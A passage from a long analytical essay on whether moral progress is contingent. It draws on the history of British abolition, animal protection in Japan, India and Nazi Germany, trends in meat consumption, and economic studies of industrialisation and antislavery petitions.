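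He has also moved somewhat toward his opponents. He told Asterisk that he now gives more weight than in his book to the Enlightenment, evangelical religion and the new respect for strong feeling. Defenders of slavery had long argued, for example, that slaves were war captives whose masters had spared their lives, but by the late eighteenth century many educated people found this ridiculous. This matters because these influences didn't depend on the American war and might have produced some other movement later.

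The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a historian can show that the trends of 1750 did not point toward abolition but can hardly estimate the probability of a movement that began only once. Brown himself says that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. He thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. If so, the movement's form, and perhaps its timing, depended on Clarkson, but its outcome did not.

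### MacAskill's molten glass

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill uses Brown's history to support a more general argument that society is like molten glass, which can take many shapes while it is hot and then sets. He calls the malleable periods moments of plasticity, when "ideas or events or institutions can take one of many forms". He thinks Britain was in one when the abolitionists began their campaign, and that we are in another now.

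MacAskill's favorite example of someone who changed values is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery firsthand in Barbados. Lay spent 27 years haranguing Philadelphia's Quakers about it, often with theatrical protests, and they found him exasperating. He also ate no meat and refused to wear leather or wool. The Quakers eventually adopted his view of slavery but not his view of animals, so persistence like his evidently isn't enough to change people's values.

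MacAskill concludes that slavery might be legal and widespread today if history had gone differently. He argues that industrialization would not have made slaves useless, because mechanical harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War, and people still pick fruit and work in mines by hand. Slaves have also worked as servants, craftsmen, bankers and civil servants. Brown similarly told 80,000 Hours that the typical slave in history was a girl or a child rather than a strong man. He added that owners have kept slaves for sex, as luxuries and as soldiers, motives that machines for cutting sugar cane don't remove.

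These arguments show that slaveholders would have kept wanting slaves, but not that everyone else would have kept allowing slavery. Brown told Asterisk that slavery could have lasted "well into the 20th century". By itself, that implies a delay of perhaps a hundred years, and Plant thought even 300 years too few for MacAskill's purposes.

Wyman-McCarthy also points out that Brown emphasizes the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill emphasizes the contingency of activists' choices. If the American war mattered most, campaigners could have done everything right in 1750 and still failed, so advocates today should mainly be organized and ready for an opening. If Clarkson's choices mattered most, a few determined people may be able to create an opening.

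A change can also depend on people who never intended it. Sentience Institute's *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* distinguishes between whether anyone can change history and whether thoughtful people can change it in the direction they want. British and American pamphleteers helped to end slavery while trying to embarrass each other. This is evidence that history was contingent, but little evidence that people can steer it deliberately.

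### Does everything look like luck close up?

Brown accepts that almost any event seems to depend on chance if you look closely enough, and asks what the world would look like if Napoleon's parents had never met. But he thinks some large changes are more contingent than others. He finds the growth of manufacturing less surprising than the attack on slavery, for instance.

He gives two reasons for treating the antislavery movement as special. The first is that it had no precedent. Enslaved people had rebelled and critics had attacked particular abuses, but people who were neither slaves nor slaveholders had never organized to abolish slavery itself, and hardly anyone had imagined that they could. The second is that the circumstances that made the movement possible existed only during a few decades.

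The lack of precedent answers the charge that Brown would call anything contingent. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened later, because it shows only that earlier conditions had not been enough. Conditions kept changing after the 1780s. Brown agrees, for example, that the spread of voting rights in western Europe helped to undermine support for slavery.

A related problem is that abolitionism succeeded only once. In its introduction to the interview, 80,000 Hours calls this "a big clue" that abolition was contingent, since an inevitable change should have happened more than once. The strength of this evidence depends on whether we count earlier generations as failed attempts. Suppose people kept slaves for 3,000 years, or about 120 generations, and each generation had the same chance of starting a lasting movement. One success suggests a chance of about 1 in 120, so without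 Clarkson's generation, a lasting movement would have taken another 3,000 years on average to start.

But if cheap printing, an elected Parliament and talk of natural rights had raised the chance to one in five per generation, a movement would have had a 59% chance of starting within the next century and an 89% chance within 250 years. One success is compatible with either possibility, and countries that acted under British pressure don't count as further tests.

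### The people who were enslaved

Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill celebrates Lay but never mentions Abraham Lincoln or the leaders of the Haitian Revolution, Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines. Schliesser says MacAskill attributes the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war or payments to slaveowners. *What We Owe the Past* also objects that MacAskill leaves out Lay's politics. Lay's biographer, Marcus Rediker, says Lay rejected the values of the marketplace as well as slavery.

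MacAskill says he concentrates on the British campaign because he wants to explain what is surprising, and he quotes Brown's remark that the causes of slave resistance "do not seem particularly mysterious". Enslaved people resisted in every slave society, so their resistance can't by itself explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and not in Rome.

This is a fair point about what made Britain different, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that slave revolts would eventually have ended slavery without a committee in London. Brown thinks a revolt large enough to do that was very difficult. Slaveholders in the Americas maimed people for small offenses, most of those who resisted hoped to free themselves and their families rather than end slavery itself, and the rebels in Haiti won in an unusual revolutionary period. These are reasons to think revolts were unlikely to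 end slavery, but they don't show that revolts would have kept failing forever.

The objection also separates campaigners from enslaved people too sharply. Brown told the Revolution 250 Podcast that the narrative by Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, was crucial to the early British movement. Still, he conceded to Asterisk that the abolitionists he wrote about did not really ask enslaved people what they wanted, and that his book made too little of this.

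### Brown on eating meat

Brown thinks the best analogy for how people once regarded slavery is how we regard eating meat. He told 80,000 Hours that he eats a lot of meat, though he knows he can't defend it. He says he may do it because he likes the taste, because he is weak, or because lots of people do. In his view, "we know exactly what we're doing," though he can imagine people 50 or 200 years from now deciding that we must not have understood.

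The analogy helps explain how eighteenth-century Britons could disapprove of slavery and still put slave-grown sugar in their tea. Brown likewise disapproves of killing animals but eats meat. In both cases the cruelty happens out of sight. He told Asterisk that this is one reason abolitionists worked so hard to make the slave trade visible.

Brown's comparison between meat eating and slavery doesn't show that meat eating will end as legal slavery did. By his account, people saw for thousands of years that slavery was wrong without abolishing it, so we can't infer much about the future from widespread guilt about meat. The later generations he imagines condemning us also have a vast choice of other foods, so they would give up much less than he would by not eating meat.

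His history also suggests why meat may be a harder target. Britons could blame slavery on Americans and planters, and could oppose it without changing how they lived. People in nearly every country eat meat, so few nations can condemn it to prove that they are better than their rivals. They can more easily condemn whaling or eating dogs if their own people do neither.

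## The view that concern for animals has not followed the same path

Some people credit wealth for moral progress and others credit Clarkson's committee, but they mostly agree that the moral circle has grown. Some sceptics doubt that it has. They think people have extended concern to some beings while withdrawing it from others, and that we can learn little about hens from the history of slaves or women.

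### Beings that no longer count

*The Narrowing Circle*, an essay by Gwern, begins with the gods, who have lost standing. The Greeks consulted oracles on affairs of state and filled Delphi with gifts. In a story from Herodotus, the god Pan complains to a messenger that the city has neglected his sacrifices, and the legislature puts the matter right. The dead have lost standing too. Families once fed their ancestors and guarded their tombs, but modern courts often set aside the wishes of dead benefactors, and manufacturers ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint. Some animals lost their connection to the gods. Snakes, for example, were among the most common sacred animals. Medieval courts also tried rats and insects, and sometimes acquitted them.

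Gwern argues that we choose our cases, calling it progress when a group gains moral standing but saying, when a group loses it, that there was never anyone there to care about. The argument can be taken further. Suppose moral views drifted at random, and people stopped caring about as many kinds of beings as they started caring about. Those alive at the end would still approve of most of the changes and see history as a slow approach to the truth, because they'd be judging by the values the drift had left them with.

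The gods are a weak example, though. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who said that the reason we don't execute witches is that we don't believe in them, which is a change in factual belief and not a moral advance. Similarly, a Greek who decided that Zeus didn't exist wasn't ignoring anyone's interests. Many sacrifices were also more like trade than concern, since people made them to get rain or victory. Ancestors are a better example because they existed and had wishes, but philosophers dispute whether anyone still has interests after death.

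Lewis's point also counts against the optimists. The United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, and Gwern suspects that this reflects safety more than mercy, since no traitor could now hand the country to an invader. If he is right, the leniency would end if the country were no longer safe. Other practices seem to have gone back and forth. Early Roman law required fathers to kill deformed newborns, and later Roman law forbade infanticide, though to little effect. Chinese judicial torture came and went with the dynasties.

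The objection that the successes were selected after the fact is hard to answer for animals. The usual list of successes consists of slaves, women, religious minorities and gay people, all of them human. A fairer test would choose the beings first and then look at what happened to each. If we had chosen dogs, horses, pigs, chickens and fish in 1800, we would find that dogs in rich countries have done well and chickens have done terribly.

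Even so, people can treat animals worse without caring about them less. A farmer in 1800 let his hens roam the yard because he had no better way to keep them, and he may not have cared about them at all. When later farmers moved hens into cages, the hens' lives got worse, but concern for them may not have changed.

### Meat and dogs in Japan

Japan seems to have given animals a high standing and then taken it away. *Not Befitting Our Divine Country* (Krämer 2008) traces the history of meat there. In 675 Emperor Tenmu banned eating cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys and roosters. He was a patron of Buddhism, which taught compassion for all beings, but he also ruled a new state that was trying to spread farming. Shinto provided another motive, since it treated blood and dead bodies as impure.

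People may spare cattle out of compassion or out of a concern for purity, but the two motives have different effects on how people treat each other. Japanese society came to regard tanners and slaughterers as defiled, and their children inherited the stigma. The taboo that protected cattle thus also helped to create a caste of outcasts. It is difficult to call this a widening of the moral circle without considering the people it excluded.

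People also ate more meat than the taboo suggests. Shops sold boar and deer as "mountain whale", and a meat shop was open in central Edo, now Tokyo, by 1760. Archaeologists have found that people in this period ate boar, deer, bears, dogs, monkeys and horses. Krämer adds that quantities were small and that the Japanese never developed livestock farming for food. The lack of livestock farming probably spared more animals than compassion did, though the two are hard to separate, because the taboo may have been one reason such farming never developed.

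The shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, who ruled from 1680 to 1709, went much further than a meat taboo. *Tokugawa Tsunayoshi* (Squires 2022) reports that he began with laws requiring people to help sick travellers and abandoned babies. He later prohibited hurting any living creature. *The Dog Shogun* (Bodart-Bailey 2006) notes that a person could be put to death for mistreating a dog. Edo's dog population grew so much that the government built kennels in the suburbs.

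Nogawa, in *The Thought of Refraining from Killing and Protecting Living Beings in Japan*, counts 116 of these edicts in Edo from 1687, of which 42 concerned dogs. One reason for the dog laws was that the city had many strays after Tsunayoshi abolished hawking in 1693, because hawkers had used dogs for hunting and fed dogs to their hawks. A popular story holds that a monk told the childless shogun to atone for killing in a past life, but the monk's diary doesn't mention it, and historians now doubt that the monk had much to do with the edicts.

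Historians disagree about how well people obeyed the edicts. Krämer counts 66 of them and infers from the repetition that people did not follow them closely. Nogawa thinks that nearly all of Japan's domains enforced them faithfully and that courts executed or banished a fair number of offenders. Both could be right, since governments often punish harshly when they can't catch many people.

The edicts ended in January 1709, the month Tsunayoshi died. Nogawa says the idea that people should not abandon children, cattle or horses lasted. Cattle and horses were useful, and perhaps it was easier to persuade people to keep looking after a horse than to respect a stray dog.

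This case shows that a ruler can protect animals by law far beyond what his subjects would choose, and that such protection may not survive him. It is weaker evidence that concern for animals and concern for people are separate, because Tsunayoshi's government protected babies and dogs under one policy. Kaibara (2022), in *Les édits de compassion*, interprets that policy as a centralizing state's attempt to civilize its subjects' manners. On that reading, Tsunayoshi had in mind a single circle of moral concern that included both people and animals, and most of his subjects didn't share it.

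After 1868 the new Meiji government wanted Western powers to treat Japan as an equal, and it promoted meat as a sign of civilization. In 1871 it ended the outcast groups' monopoly on the meat and leather trades, and in 1872 it publicized the emperor's first taste of beef. The reformer Fukuzawa Yukichi attributed the refusal to eat meat to religious superstition. Nippon.com's *Remarkable Recovery* reports that Tokyo had more than 550 beef-pot restaurants by 1877, although some passers-by still held their noses. The article dates the end of the taboo to 1923, when an American destroyer brought canned corned beef to earthquake survivors.

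Japan opened a trade to people outside a despised caste and began to eat more animals as part of the same program. Modernization theory describes this episode rather well, since development freed people from inherited rules, including one that had protected cattle.

### Restraint in China and India

Chinese Buddhists developed their own ways of sparing animals. In the sixth century the monk Zhiyi lived near a coast where villagers trapped fish in weirs. He gave up his robes and collected donations to buy one weir, then turned it into a pond where nobody would fish. A thousand years later the monk Zhuhong wrote an essay against killing. In a passage that Nogawa quotes, Zhuhong says the essay went through more than ten printings. Japanese publishers soon translated it.

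The arguments and institutions survived, but they had little effect on what people ate once they could afford meat. China's meat supply rose from about 4 kg a person a year in the early 1960s to more than 60 kg recently, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Most Chinese people in 1961 were too poor to eat much meat whatever they believed, so their low consumption is weak evidence of concern for animals.

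India is harder to explain away. The teaching of *ahimsa*, or nonviolence toward living things, is at least 2,500 years old, and the emperor Ashoka issued edicts protecting animals in the third century BC. The average Indian still eats only around 5 kg of meat a year. People in Pakistan, which is poorer, eat roughly three times as much, so low income can't be the whole reason.

This does show that a moral tradition can limit meat eating for a very long time. But its scope is uneven, since Indians drink a great deal of milk and increasingly eat chicken. In the late nineteenth century, British campaigners against animal experiments found little support among Indians. A large movement to protect cows in the same period was at least as much about Hindu nationalism as about the cows' welfare. Gwern asks what would happen to India's cows if the country gave up Hinduism. If their safety depends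 on their sacredness, a more secular India might be worse for them, even if it were better for women or low-caste Hindus.

### The German law of 1933

On 24 November 1933, ten months after Hitler took office, his government enacted Germany's first national animal protection law. *Animal Protection Law* (1933), in German History in Documents and Images, forbids overworking animals, force-feeding poultry or tearing the legs off live frogs. It requires a permit for painful experiments and sets a maximum of two years in prison for cruelty. *Understanding Nazi Animal Protection and the Holocaust* (Arluke and Sax, 1992) reports that legal writers of the time saw the law's protection of animals for their own sake as new. That counts as an expansion of the moral circle as defined here.

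How much the law helped animals is less clear. Arluke and Sax doubt that officials enforced it vigorously outside Prussia, and they cite evidence that Nazi doctors experimented on animals in secret. Apart from its penalties, the law went little further than British law. It banned only torture without a "reasonable, justified purpose", and farmers could generally claim one.

The historian Mieke Roscher doubts that kindness had much to do with Nazi policy in general. In De Gruyter's *Bred for the Reich*, she describes a state that tracked the bloodlines of cattle, ranked horses by "racial fitness" and withheld rations from farmers who missed their targets. Roscher (2017) adds in *Veterinary Medicine and Animal Welfare Discourses in the Third Reich* that the regime, with help from leading vets, made the more radical animal protectionists conform to its ideology.

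Arluke and Sax offer three explanations for how the regime could protect animals and murder people. First, many leading Nazis seem to have liked animals and disliked human beings. Second, animal protection gave the regime a convenient way to attack Jews. One of its first measures, in April 1933, regulated animal slaughter, and German animal protectionists had campaigned against kosher butchering since around 1900. Third, the Nazis blurred the line between humans and animals, which let them rank some animals above some people. For example, Deutschlandmuseum's *The first German animal welfare law* quotes Heinrich Himmler, who organized much of the Holocaust, boasting of the Germans' "decent attitude" to animals and calling it a crime to worry about Russian "human animals" who collapsed at forced labour.

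The third explanation is uncomfortable for Singer, because he also wants people to stop treating the species boundary as morally basic. His aim is to raise the moral status of animals, whereas the Nazis rejected the boundary to lower the status of people. The Nazi case shows that a society can legislate for animals without first including all human beings in its moral concern. It doesn't suggest that concern for animals makes people cruel, since Britain had similar laws and no Holocaust.

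The German law outlived its author, unlike Tsunayoshi's edicts. West Germany kept it until 1972, and DRZE's *German Animal Welfare Act* says that the replacement took over essential provisions. The law may have lasted because it required much less of ordinary people. Its ban on tearing the legs off frogs, for example, inconvenienced hardly anyone, whereas every resident of Edo had to live with the dogs.

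### What people eat as they get richer

Richer countries eat more animals, which suggests that wealth does not make people treat animals better. According to the FAO, meat consumption in the United States has risen from about 90 kg per person in 1961 to more than 120 kg, and world production has grown roughly fivefold, to over 350 million tonnes a year. Quillette's slaughter figures work out to about four animals per living person in 1975 and ten now, so population growth explains less than half of the increase in slaughter.

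Those figures leave out fish. Alison Mood and colleagues estimate in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (2023) that between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish were killed for food in 2019. A 2025 report from Rethink Priorities suggests that the number of farmed animals alive at any one time, including invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, could as much as double between 2023 and 2033.

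An optimist can reply that the harm will peak. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed it for inequality, and others later applied it to pollution. Joshua Frank (2008) carried it over to animals in *Is There an "Animal Welfare Kuznets Curve"?*. Researchers usually test for such a curve by fitting

*H* = *a* + *b* ln *Y* + *c* (ln *Y*)²,

where *H* is harm and *Y* is income per person. If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, harm rises and then falls, and it peaks where ln *Y* = −*b*/2*c*.

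There is some evidence that meat consumption levels off in rich countries. Clare Whitton and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Approaching Peak Meat Consumption?*, compared 35 countries from 2000 to 2019 and found that above an income of about $40,000 a person, further growth was no longer associated with eating more meat. But consumption clearly fell in only three of the countries, New Zealand, Canada and Switzerland, and a Kuznets curve would require it to fall as incomes kept rising. Germany has since become a better example of a decline, with official estimates of about 61 kg a person in 2018 and about 52 kg in 2023, although food prices also rose sharply in those years.

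Kilograms are also a poor measure of harm. Suppose a steer yields 200 kg of meat and a chicken 2 kg. Someone who eats 20 kg of beef a year accounts for a tenth of a steer. If she eats a quarter less meat and switches to chicken, perhaps for her heart or the climate, she accounts for seven and a half chickens. That is 75 times as many animals killed, most likely after worse lives. A country's meat consumption by weight could therefore peak decades before the number of animals killed for it does.

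The harm done to each animal could still fall if farms improve. A Kuznets curve for animals is most believable here, because richer shoppers can pay more for eggs from hens kept in better conditions. To estimate total harm, one would multiply the number of animals of each species by how long they live and by how bad their lives are. Nobody has good estimates of how bad their lives are across countries and decades, so claims that we have passed the worst are mostly guesswork.

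### Laws and attitudes across countries

Laws fit the optimists' view somewhat better than diets do. The charity World Animal Protection graded 50 countries' animal laws and policies from A to G in its *Animal Protection Index* (2020). No country got an A, and the six that got a B were all rich: Austria, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. But India got a C, the United States a D and Japan an E, although the average Japanese person earns many times what the average Indian does. The top six are also all in western Europe, and most have spent decades under shared European rules, so because of Galton's problem they should count as far fewer than six independent cases.

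The index also grades governments on their written laws and policies, so a country can earn a good mark while it farms animals intensively, as Denmark does with pigs.

Psychologists measure attitudes more directly with the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Charlie Crimston and colleagues introduced in 2016. It lists 30 entities, from relatives to foreigners, chickens and trees. People place each one in an inner circle, an outer circle, the fringes or outside, which score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Kelly Kirkland and colleagues used this approach in 36 countries for *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2023). People had smaller moral circles where they trusted others less, thought their society was breaking down or saw more economic inequality. Actual income inequality made no clear difference.

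Their results fit Buchanan and Powell's idea that safety makes people more inclusive. They can't show that trust came first, because the researchers surveyed each country only once. A single total also can't show whether a moral circle is one quantity, which is what sceptics question. Someone who gives 3 points to each of 15 human entities and nothing to the rest gets the same score as someone who spreads 45 points across every species.

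In American polls, concern for animals seems to have risen, but vegetarianism, the diet that would most obviously express it, has not. The share who told Gallup that animals deserve the same rights as people rose from 25% in 2008 to 32% in 2015. Yet 6% called themselves vegetarian in 1999, 5% in 2012 and 4% in 2023. Even these figures overstate vegetarianism, because many people who call themselves vegetarian sometimes eat meat.

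People may also not see eating meat as a moral issue at all. In a recent Pew Research Center poll, it drew no more disapproval than using contraceptives. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys in which nearly half of those with an opinion backed a ban on slaughterhouses, unless many of them hadn't thought about what a ban would mean. In an actual vote in 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming over 25 years.

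### Do attitudes lead?

Optimists reasonably reply that attitudes change first and behaviour follows once it requires little sacrifice. On this view, most people already dislike what happens to farm animals, but they put up with it because meat is tasty and the alternatives are worse or cost more. If they had a good substitute at a lower price, they would switch, then vote to ban what they no longer needed. Like the Britons who signed petitions against the slave trade, meat eaters would then have little to give up.

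Sceptics think the attitudes are shallow. They argue that people tell pollsters they care about animals because saying so requires no sacrifice and sounds decent, and that these people would go on eating meat from habit, for status or because it seems natural.

Both readings fit the present facts, since both predict high concern and high consumption while meat is cheap and good. Their predictions differ once alternatives cost no more than meat. If concern is real but expensive to act on, people who disapprove of factory farming should switch much faster than those who don't. If it is shallow, the two groups should switch at about the same rate, as they would for any new product. An overall fall in meat sales wouldn't show which reading is right, because people also switch for their health or to save money.

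In one early trial, a student dining hall offered dishes made with a plant-based ground beef that tastes very like real beef, at the same price and from the same counter. Students ate only slightly less beef. The trial covered only one campus and one kind of meat, and diners may need years to get used to a new food. Still, the result is discouraging because students are younger and probably more sympathetic to animals than most people.

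Behaviour may also shape attitudes. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status and mind to meat animals* (2010), Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave some people dried beef and others dried nuts. Those who ate beef then expressed less moral concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. If one snack can have this effect even briefly, a lifetime of eating meat may have a larger one, and polls of meat eaters would understate how much people could come to care about animals.

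In that case, the optimists might be right about the outcome but wrong about the order, with cheap substitutes changing diets first and opinions afterwards. Researchers could test this by following people who give up meat for reasons unrelated to animals, such as those who develop an allergy to red meat after a tick bite. If they come to care more about cows over the next few years, while similar people who weren't bitten do not, then eating habits are shaping moral views. If they switch to chicken and their concern for cows doesn't grow, the result would favour the sceptics.

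## Would slavery have ended without the abolitionists?

If British slavery was already failing when Clarkson's committee first met, the campaign may only have hastened its end. The historian Eric Williams made the classic case for this view in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's early factories, whose owners later had no use for the slave colonies.

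### Was the sugar business in decline?

Williams dated the Caribbean planters' economic trouble from the American War of Independence. They had worn out their soil and run up debts, and they stayed in business only because tariffs kept cheaper sugar out of Britain. They then grew more than British buyers wanted. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," he wrote (quoted in a review essay in The New York Review of Books), and he explained emancipation in 1833 the same way. He admired the abolitionists' propaganda but didn't think it decided whether slavery ended. Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, calls this view by its usual name, the decline thesis.

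The historian Seymour Drescher attacked Williams's argument in *Econocide* (1977), whose title implies that Britain killed a healthy business. He used trade statistics, the kind of evidence Williams had relied on. Trade between Britain and its Caribbean colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s and didn't begin its long decline until well after 1807. Around 1807, the colonies grew more than half the world's sugar, and Britain had recently conquered Trinidad and Demerara, where planters could have grown cane on much empty land.

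The real decline came after the ban on the slave trade, largely because of it. Deaths outnumbered births among slaves in most sugar colonies, so planters depended on new captives. Between 1807 and 1834 the slave population fell by 10.8% in Jamaica and by 25.3% in the newer sugar colonies, while planters in Cuba and Brazil kept importing people. Even so, the British colonies exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined until Parliament ended slavery.

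Abolition also cost Britain more than governments usually spend to close a failing business. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's national output. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) cites an estimate that the total cost, including naval patrols, lost trade and higher sugar prices, was nearly 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

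Most historians now side with Drescher on this point. Drescher (2011), in *Antislavery Debates*, names Selwyn Carrington and Ryden as dissenters, and Sinha, in *The Problem of Abolition in the Age of Capitalism*, considers Ryden's 2009 book an unsuccessful attempt to revive Williams. But the review essay notes that Drescher never explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were in decline. Perhaps they were thinking of Barbados and the other old, small colonies. MPs vote on what they believe, so a mistaken belief in decline could have helped the abolitionists as much as real decline.

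Some evidence suggests that economic arguments did help. Santin (2014) analysed the parliamentary debates and concluded that the ban passed once abolitionist MPs deliberately used more economic arguments in their speeches. In 1806, for example, they had won a ban on supplying slaves to foreign colonies by presenting it as a way to hurt Britain's enemies in wartime. This shows that appeals to self-interest helped abolitionists win support, a much weaker claim than Williams's.

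Two parts of Williams's argument have lasted better. Sinha thinks he was right that slavery mattered to early British capitalism, and recent work by Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth finds that slaveholding made parts of Britain richer and moved them from farming into industry. Others have argued that slavery was profitable but not central to industrialization. Williams also saw that the sugar trade could matter less to Britain even while it grew, because the rest of the economy was growing faster, so each decade a smaller share of Britons had an income from sugar to defend. If both points are right, slavery helped to pay for the rise of a class that turned against it.

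### Factory owners and free labour

Capitalism may also have helped end slavery by influencing ideas. David Brion Davis argued in *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975) that antislavery appealed to Britain's new employers because it made wage labour look good. Factory owners wanted people to accept long hours under close supervision. If slavery was "a unique moral aberration", as Davis summarized the antislavery view, then a mill hand who could legally quit had nothing so serious to complain about. Davis didn't think anyone planned this, but he thought it explained how the cause of a few reformers won over people with power.

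The theory that antislavery served to keep workers quiet fits Josiah Wedgwood, a pottery manufacturer and antislavery campaigner who ran his works like an autocrat, but it doesn't fit many other abolitionists. Sinha points out that the early Quaker critics of slavery included a sailor, a tailor and an indentured servant, and that several of them also disliked commerce. The rich Quaker bankers whom Davis emphasized joined the cause only under pressure. Labour radicals and abolitionists were often the same people, which would be surprising if the theory were right.

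David Eltis's account relies less on hidden motives. In the early eighteenth century, respectable writers such as Bishop Berkeley recommended enslaving British beggars, since exporters wanted cheap labour. By the end of the century, more manufacturers were selling to British workers and had started to think that good wages made people work harder and buy more. These employers had less use for coercion at home, although their workers bought more and more slave-grown sugar.

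If Davis or Eltis is right, industry should have produced opponents of slavery wherever it grew. Figueroa and Fouka tested this within Britain.

### Coal, water mills and petitions

Figueroa and Fouka start from a simple model. A group joins a campaign if

(*v* − *y*) × Δ*π* > *c*,

where *v* is how much the group values abolition, *y* is the slavery income it would lose, Δ*π* is how much its support raises the chance of success, and *c* is the cost of taking part. The cost falls as more people join. Suppose Quakers are already campaigning, so that joining costs manufacturers 3. They value abolition at 100, would lose nothing by it, and could raise its chances by two percentage points. Joining is worth only 2 to them, so they stay out. If industry then makes them influential enough to raise the chances by four points, joining is worth 4 and they come in. That lowers the cost for shopkeepers,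 who may join without having become any richer or kinder.

To see whether industry had this effect, they matched 12,124 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. No one recorded how industrial each parish was from year to year, so they used two stand-ins. One is how much of a parish lies over coal, multiplied by national coal consumption in that year. The other is how many water mills it had in the fifteenth century, multiplied by an index of national industrial output. The petitions could not have affected where coal lay or where mills had stood centuries earlier. They then compared each parish with itself over time, after removing changes common to all parishes in the same year.

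Petitions grew 19.4% more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and 21% more in parishes with ten old mills than in those without any. Most parishes sent no petitions in most years, and the method adds one to every count, so for a parish that would otherwise have sent none, an extra 20% means about one petition every five years. That is a lot, since the average parish sent about one petition for every ten years studied.

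The estimates shrink by about a third for coal and a fifth for mills once parishes can follow different trends according to factors such as terrain, latitude and distance from London. Because old mill villages might also have been unusual in ways that nobody measured, the researchers predicted mill locations from river flow and slope, which together determine how much power a mill can get. This made the estimate roughly 15 to 20 times as large. They suggest reasons for the increase, such as gaps in the medieval records, but when an estimate changes that much, it's safer to rely on the smaller one.

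People in industrial parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities. They did not petition more *in favour* of slavery, so the result doesn't just reflect more petitioning of every kind in growing towns.

We mostly don't know who signed the petitions, because a fire at Parliament in 1834 destroyed nearly all the signatures. One list of 2,348 names survives, from Manchester in 1806. Family historians found occupations for 281 of the signatories, and the largest group was manufacturers, with 43. About 7.8% of the town's manufacturers had signed, compared with 0.5% of its textile workers. Manufacturers also signed earlier, on page 3 on average, compared with page 5 for people with other known occupations. But the occupations come from trade directories, which listed business owners more completely than their workers, so the true gap between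 owners and workers was probably smaller.

Manufacturers were also prominent at the start. Among 3,463 men with entries in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography*, 162 subscribed to the London committee's society in 1787. Being a Quaker was the strongest predictor of membership, followed by having manufacturing interests, and manufacturers gave the most money.

### Who voted against slavery

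In 1833 the House of Commons voted on how long freed people would have to work as unpaid or poorly paid "apprentices", and on how much to pay their owners. MPs with industrial interests were 36 percentage points more likely than others to take the antislavery side at least once. The gap was still 27 points after controls for party, religion, education, class and constituency. But there were only 25 such MPs. The 36-point gap works out at 18 of them taking the antislavery side, against a little over a third of other MPs, so a few different votes would have changed it noticeably.

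They had little to lose from abolition, since only one of the 25 appears in the records of British slave ownership, compared with about 30% of MPs who were merchants and 15% of those from the gentry. MPs with ties to slavery were about 20 percentage points less likely to vote against it. But income can't be the whole explanation, because sons of the nobility had few ties to slavery and still leaned towards the planters, though not by a statistically clear margin.

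Figueroa and Fouka think the rest is due to values. They counted moral words in 7,798 parliamentary speeches and subtracted the count for loyalty and authority from the count for harm and fairness. Industrialists scored higher, even when the debate had nothing to do with slavery. This is the weakest part of the study. Counting words is a crude way to find out what somebody believes, and all the MPs' recorded characteristics together explain only about 0.2% of the variation between speeches. When MPs are compared only with others speaking in the same debate, the industrialists' lead halves and could be due to chance.

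They did better at ruling out other explanations. Williams and Adam Smith both thought that manufacturers would gain from breaking the sugar monopoly, but MPs' positions on free trade don't predict how they voted on slavery. Neither do petitions from their constituencies. At least 130 successful candidates had pledged before the election to support abolition, but industrialists were no more likely than others to have pledged, which suggests that the industrialists weren't just trying to win votes.

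### Why industry wasn't enough

The study gives good evidence of a structural cause, since industry strengthened antislavery in Britain and didn't depend on Clarkson. But it can't show that abolition was inevitable, partly because its method removes the effects of anything that changed everywhere in the same year. That includes the founding of the London committee, the printing of the *Brookes* diagram and everything else the national campaign did. The study shows where an existing campaign found support.

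The model has the same limitation, because somebody has to join first. In the example above, joining cost manufacturers 3 because Quakers were already at work. Without the Quakers, if the cost had been 5, even the richer manufacturers would not have joined. Industrial growth can lead to a mass movement only if a few people with unusual convictions are there to start it. Brown could accept nearly all of this.

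Industrialists in other countries didn't always behave like the British ones, either. Sinha notes that many northern American manufacturers sympathized with the southern slaveholders they did business with. In Spain, Catalan textile makers who sold cloth to a protected Cuban market fought against abolition in the 1870s. France had factories and an antislavery society by the 1830s, but never a mass movement like Britain's. Industry seems to have helped abolition under fairly specific conditions, where its owners were outsiders with liberal views and few ties to slavery.

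If this model applies to animals, how a country treats them probably depends on which groups are gaining influence rather than on how rich the country is. A growing industry whose owners and workers earn nothing from livestock could weaken the farm lobby, as manufacturers weakened the planters, although those owners and workers would still buy cheap chicken.

### Slavery that faded without a campaign

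Slavery had ended in England once before. The Domesday survey of 1086 lists about 28,000 slaves, roughly a tenth of the people recorded. By around 1200 hardly any were left, though no law had freed them. Landlords seem to have found it cheaper to give people a plot and claim part of their labour than to feed them all year. The Church disliked the sale of Christians, and Bishop Wulfstan of Worcester preached against Bristol's slave trade with Ireland until the merchants gave it up. Six centuries later, Bristol merchants were shipping Africans to the Caribbean.

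Most former slaves became serfs, tied to the land and to a lord. After the plague of 1348 killed a third or more of the population, labour was scarce, so English peasants could bargain for better terms or run away, and serfdom had practically gone from England by 1600. In Prussia, Poland and Russia, scarce labour instead helped to bind peasants more tightly over the next few centuries, because lords there had the power to stop them leaving.

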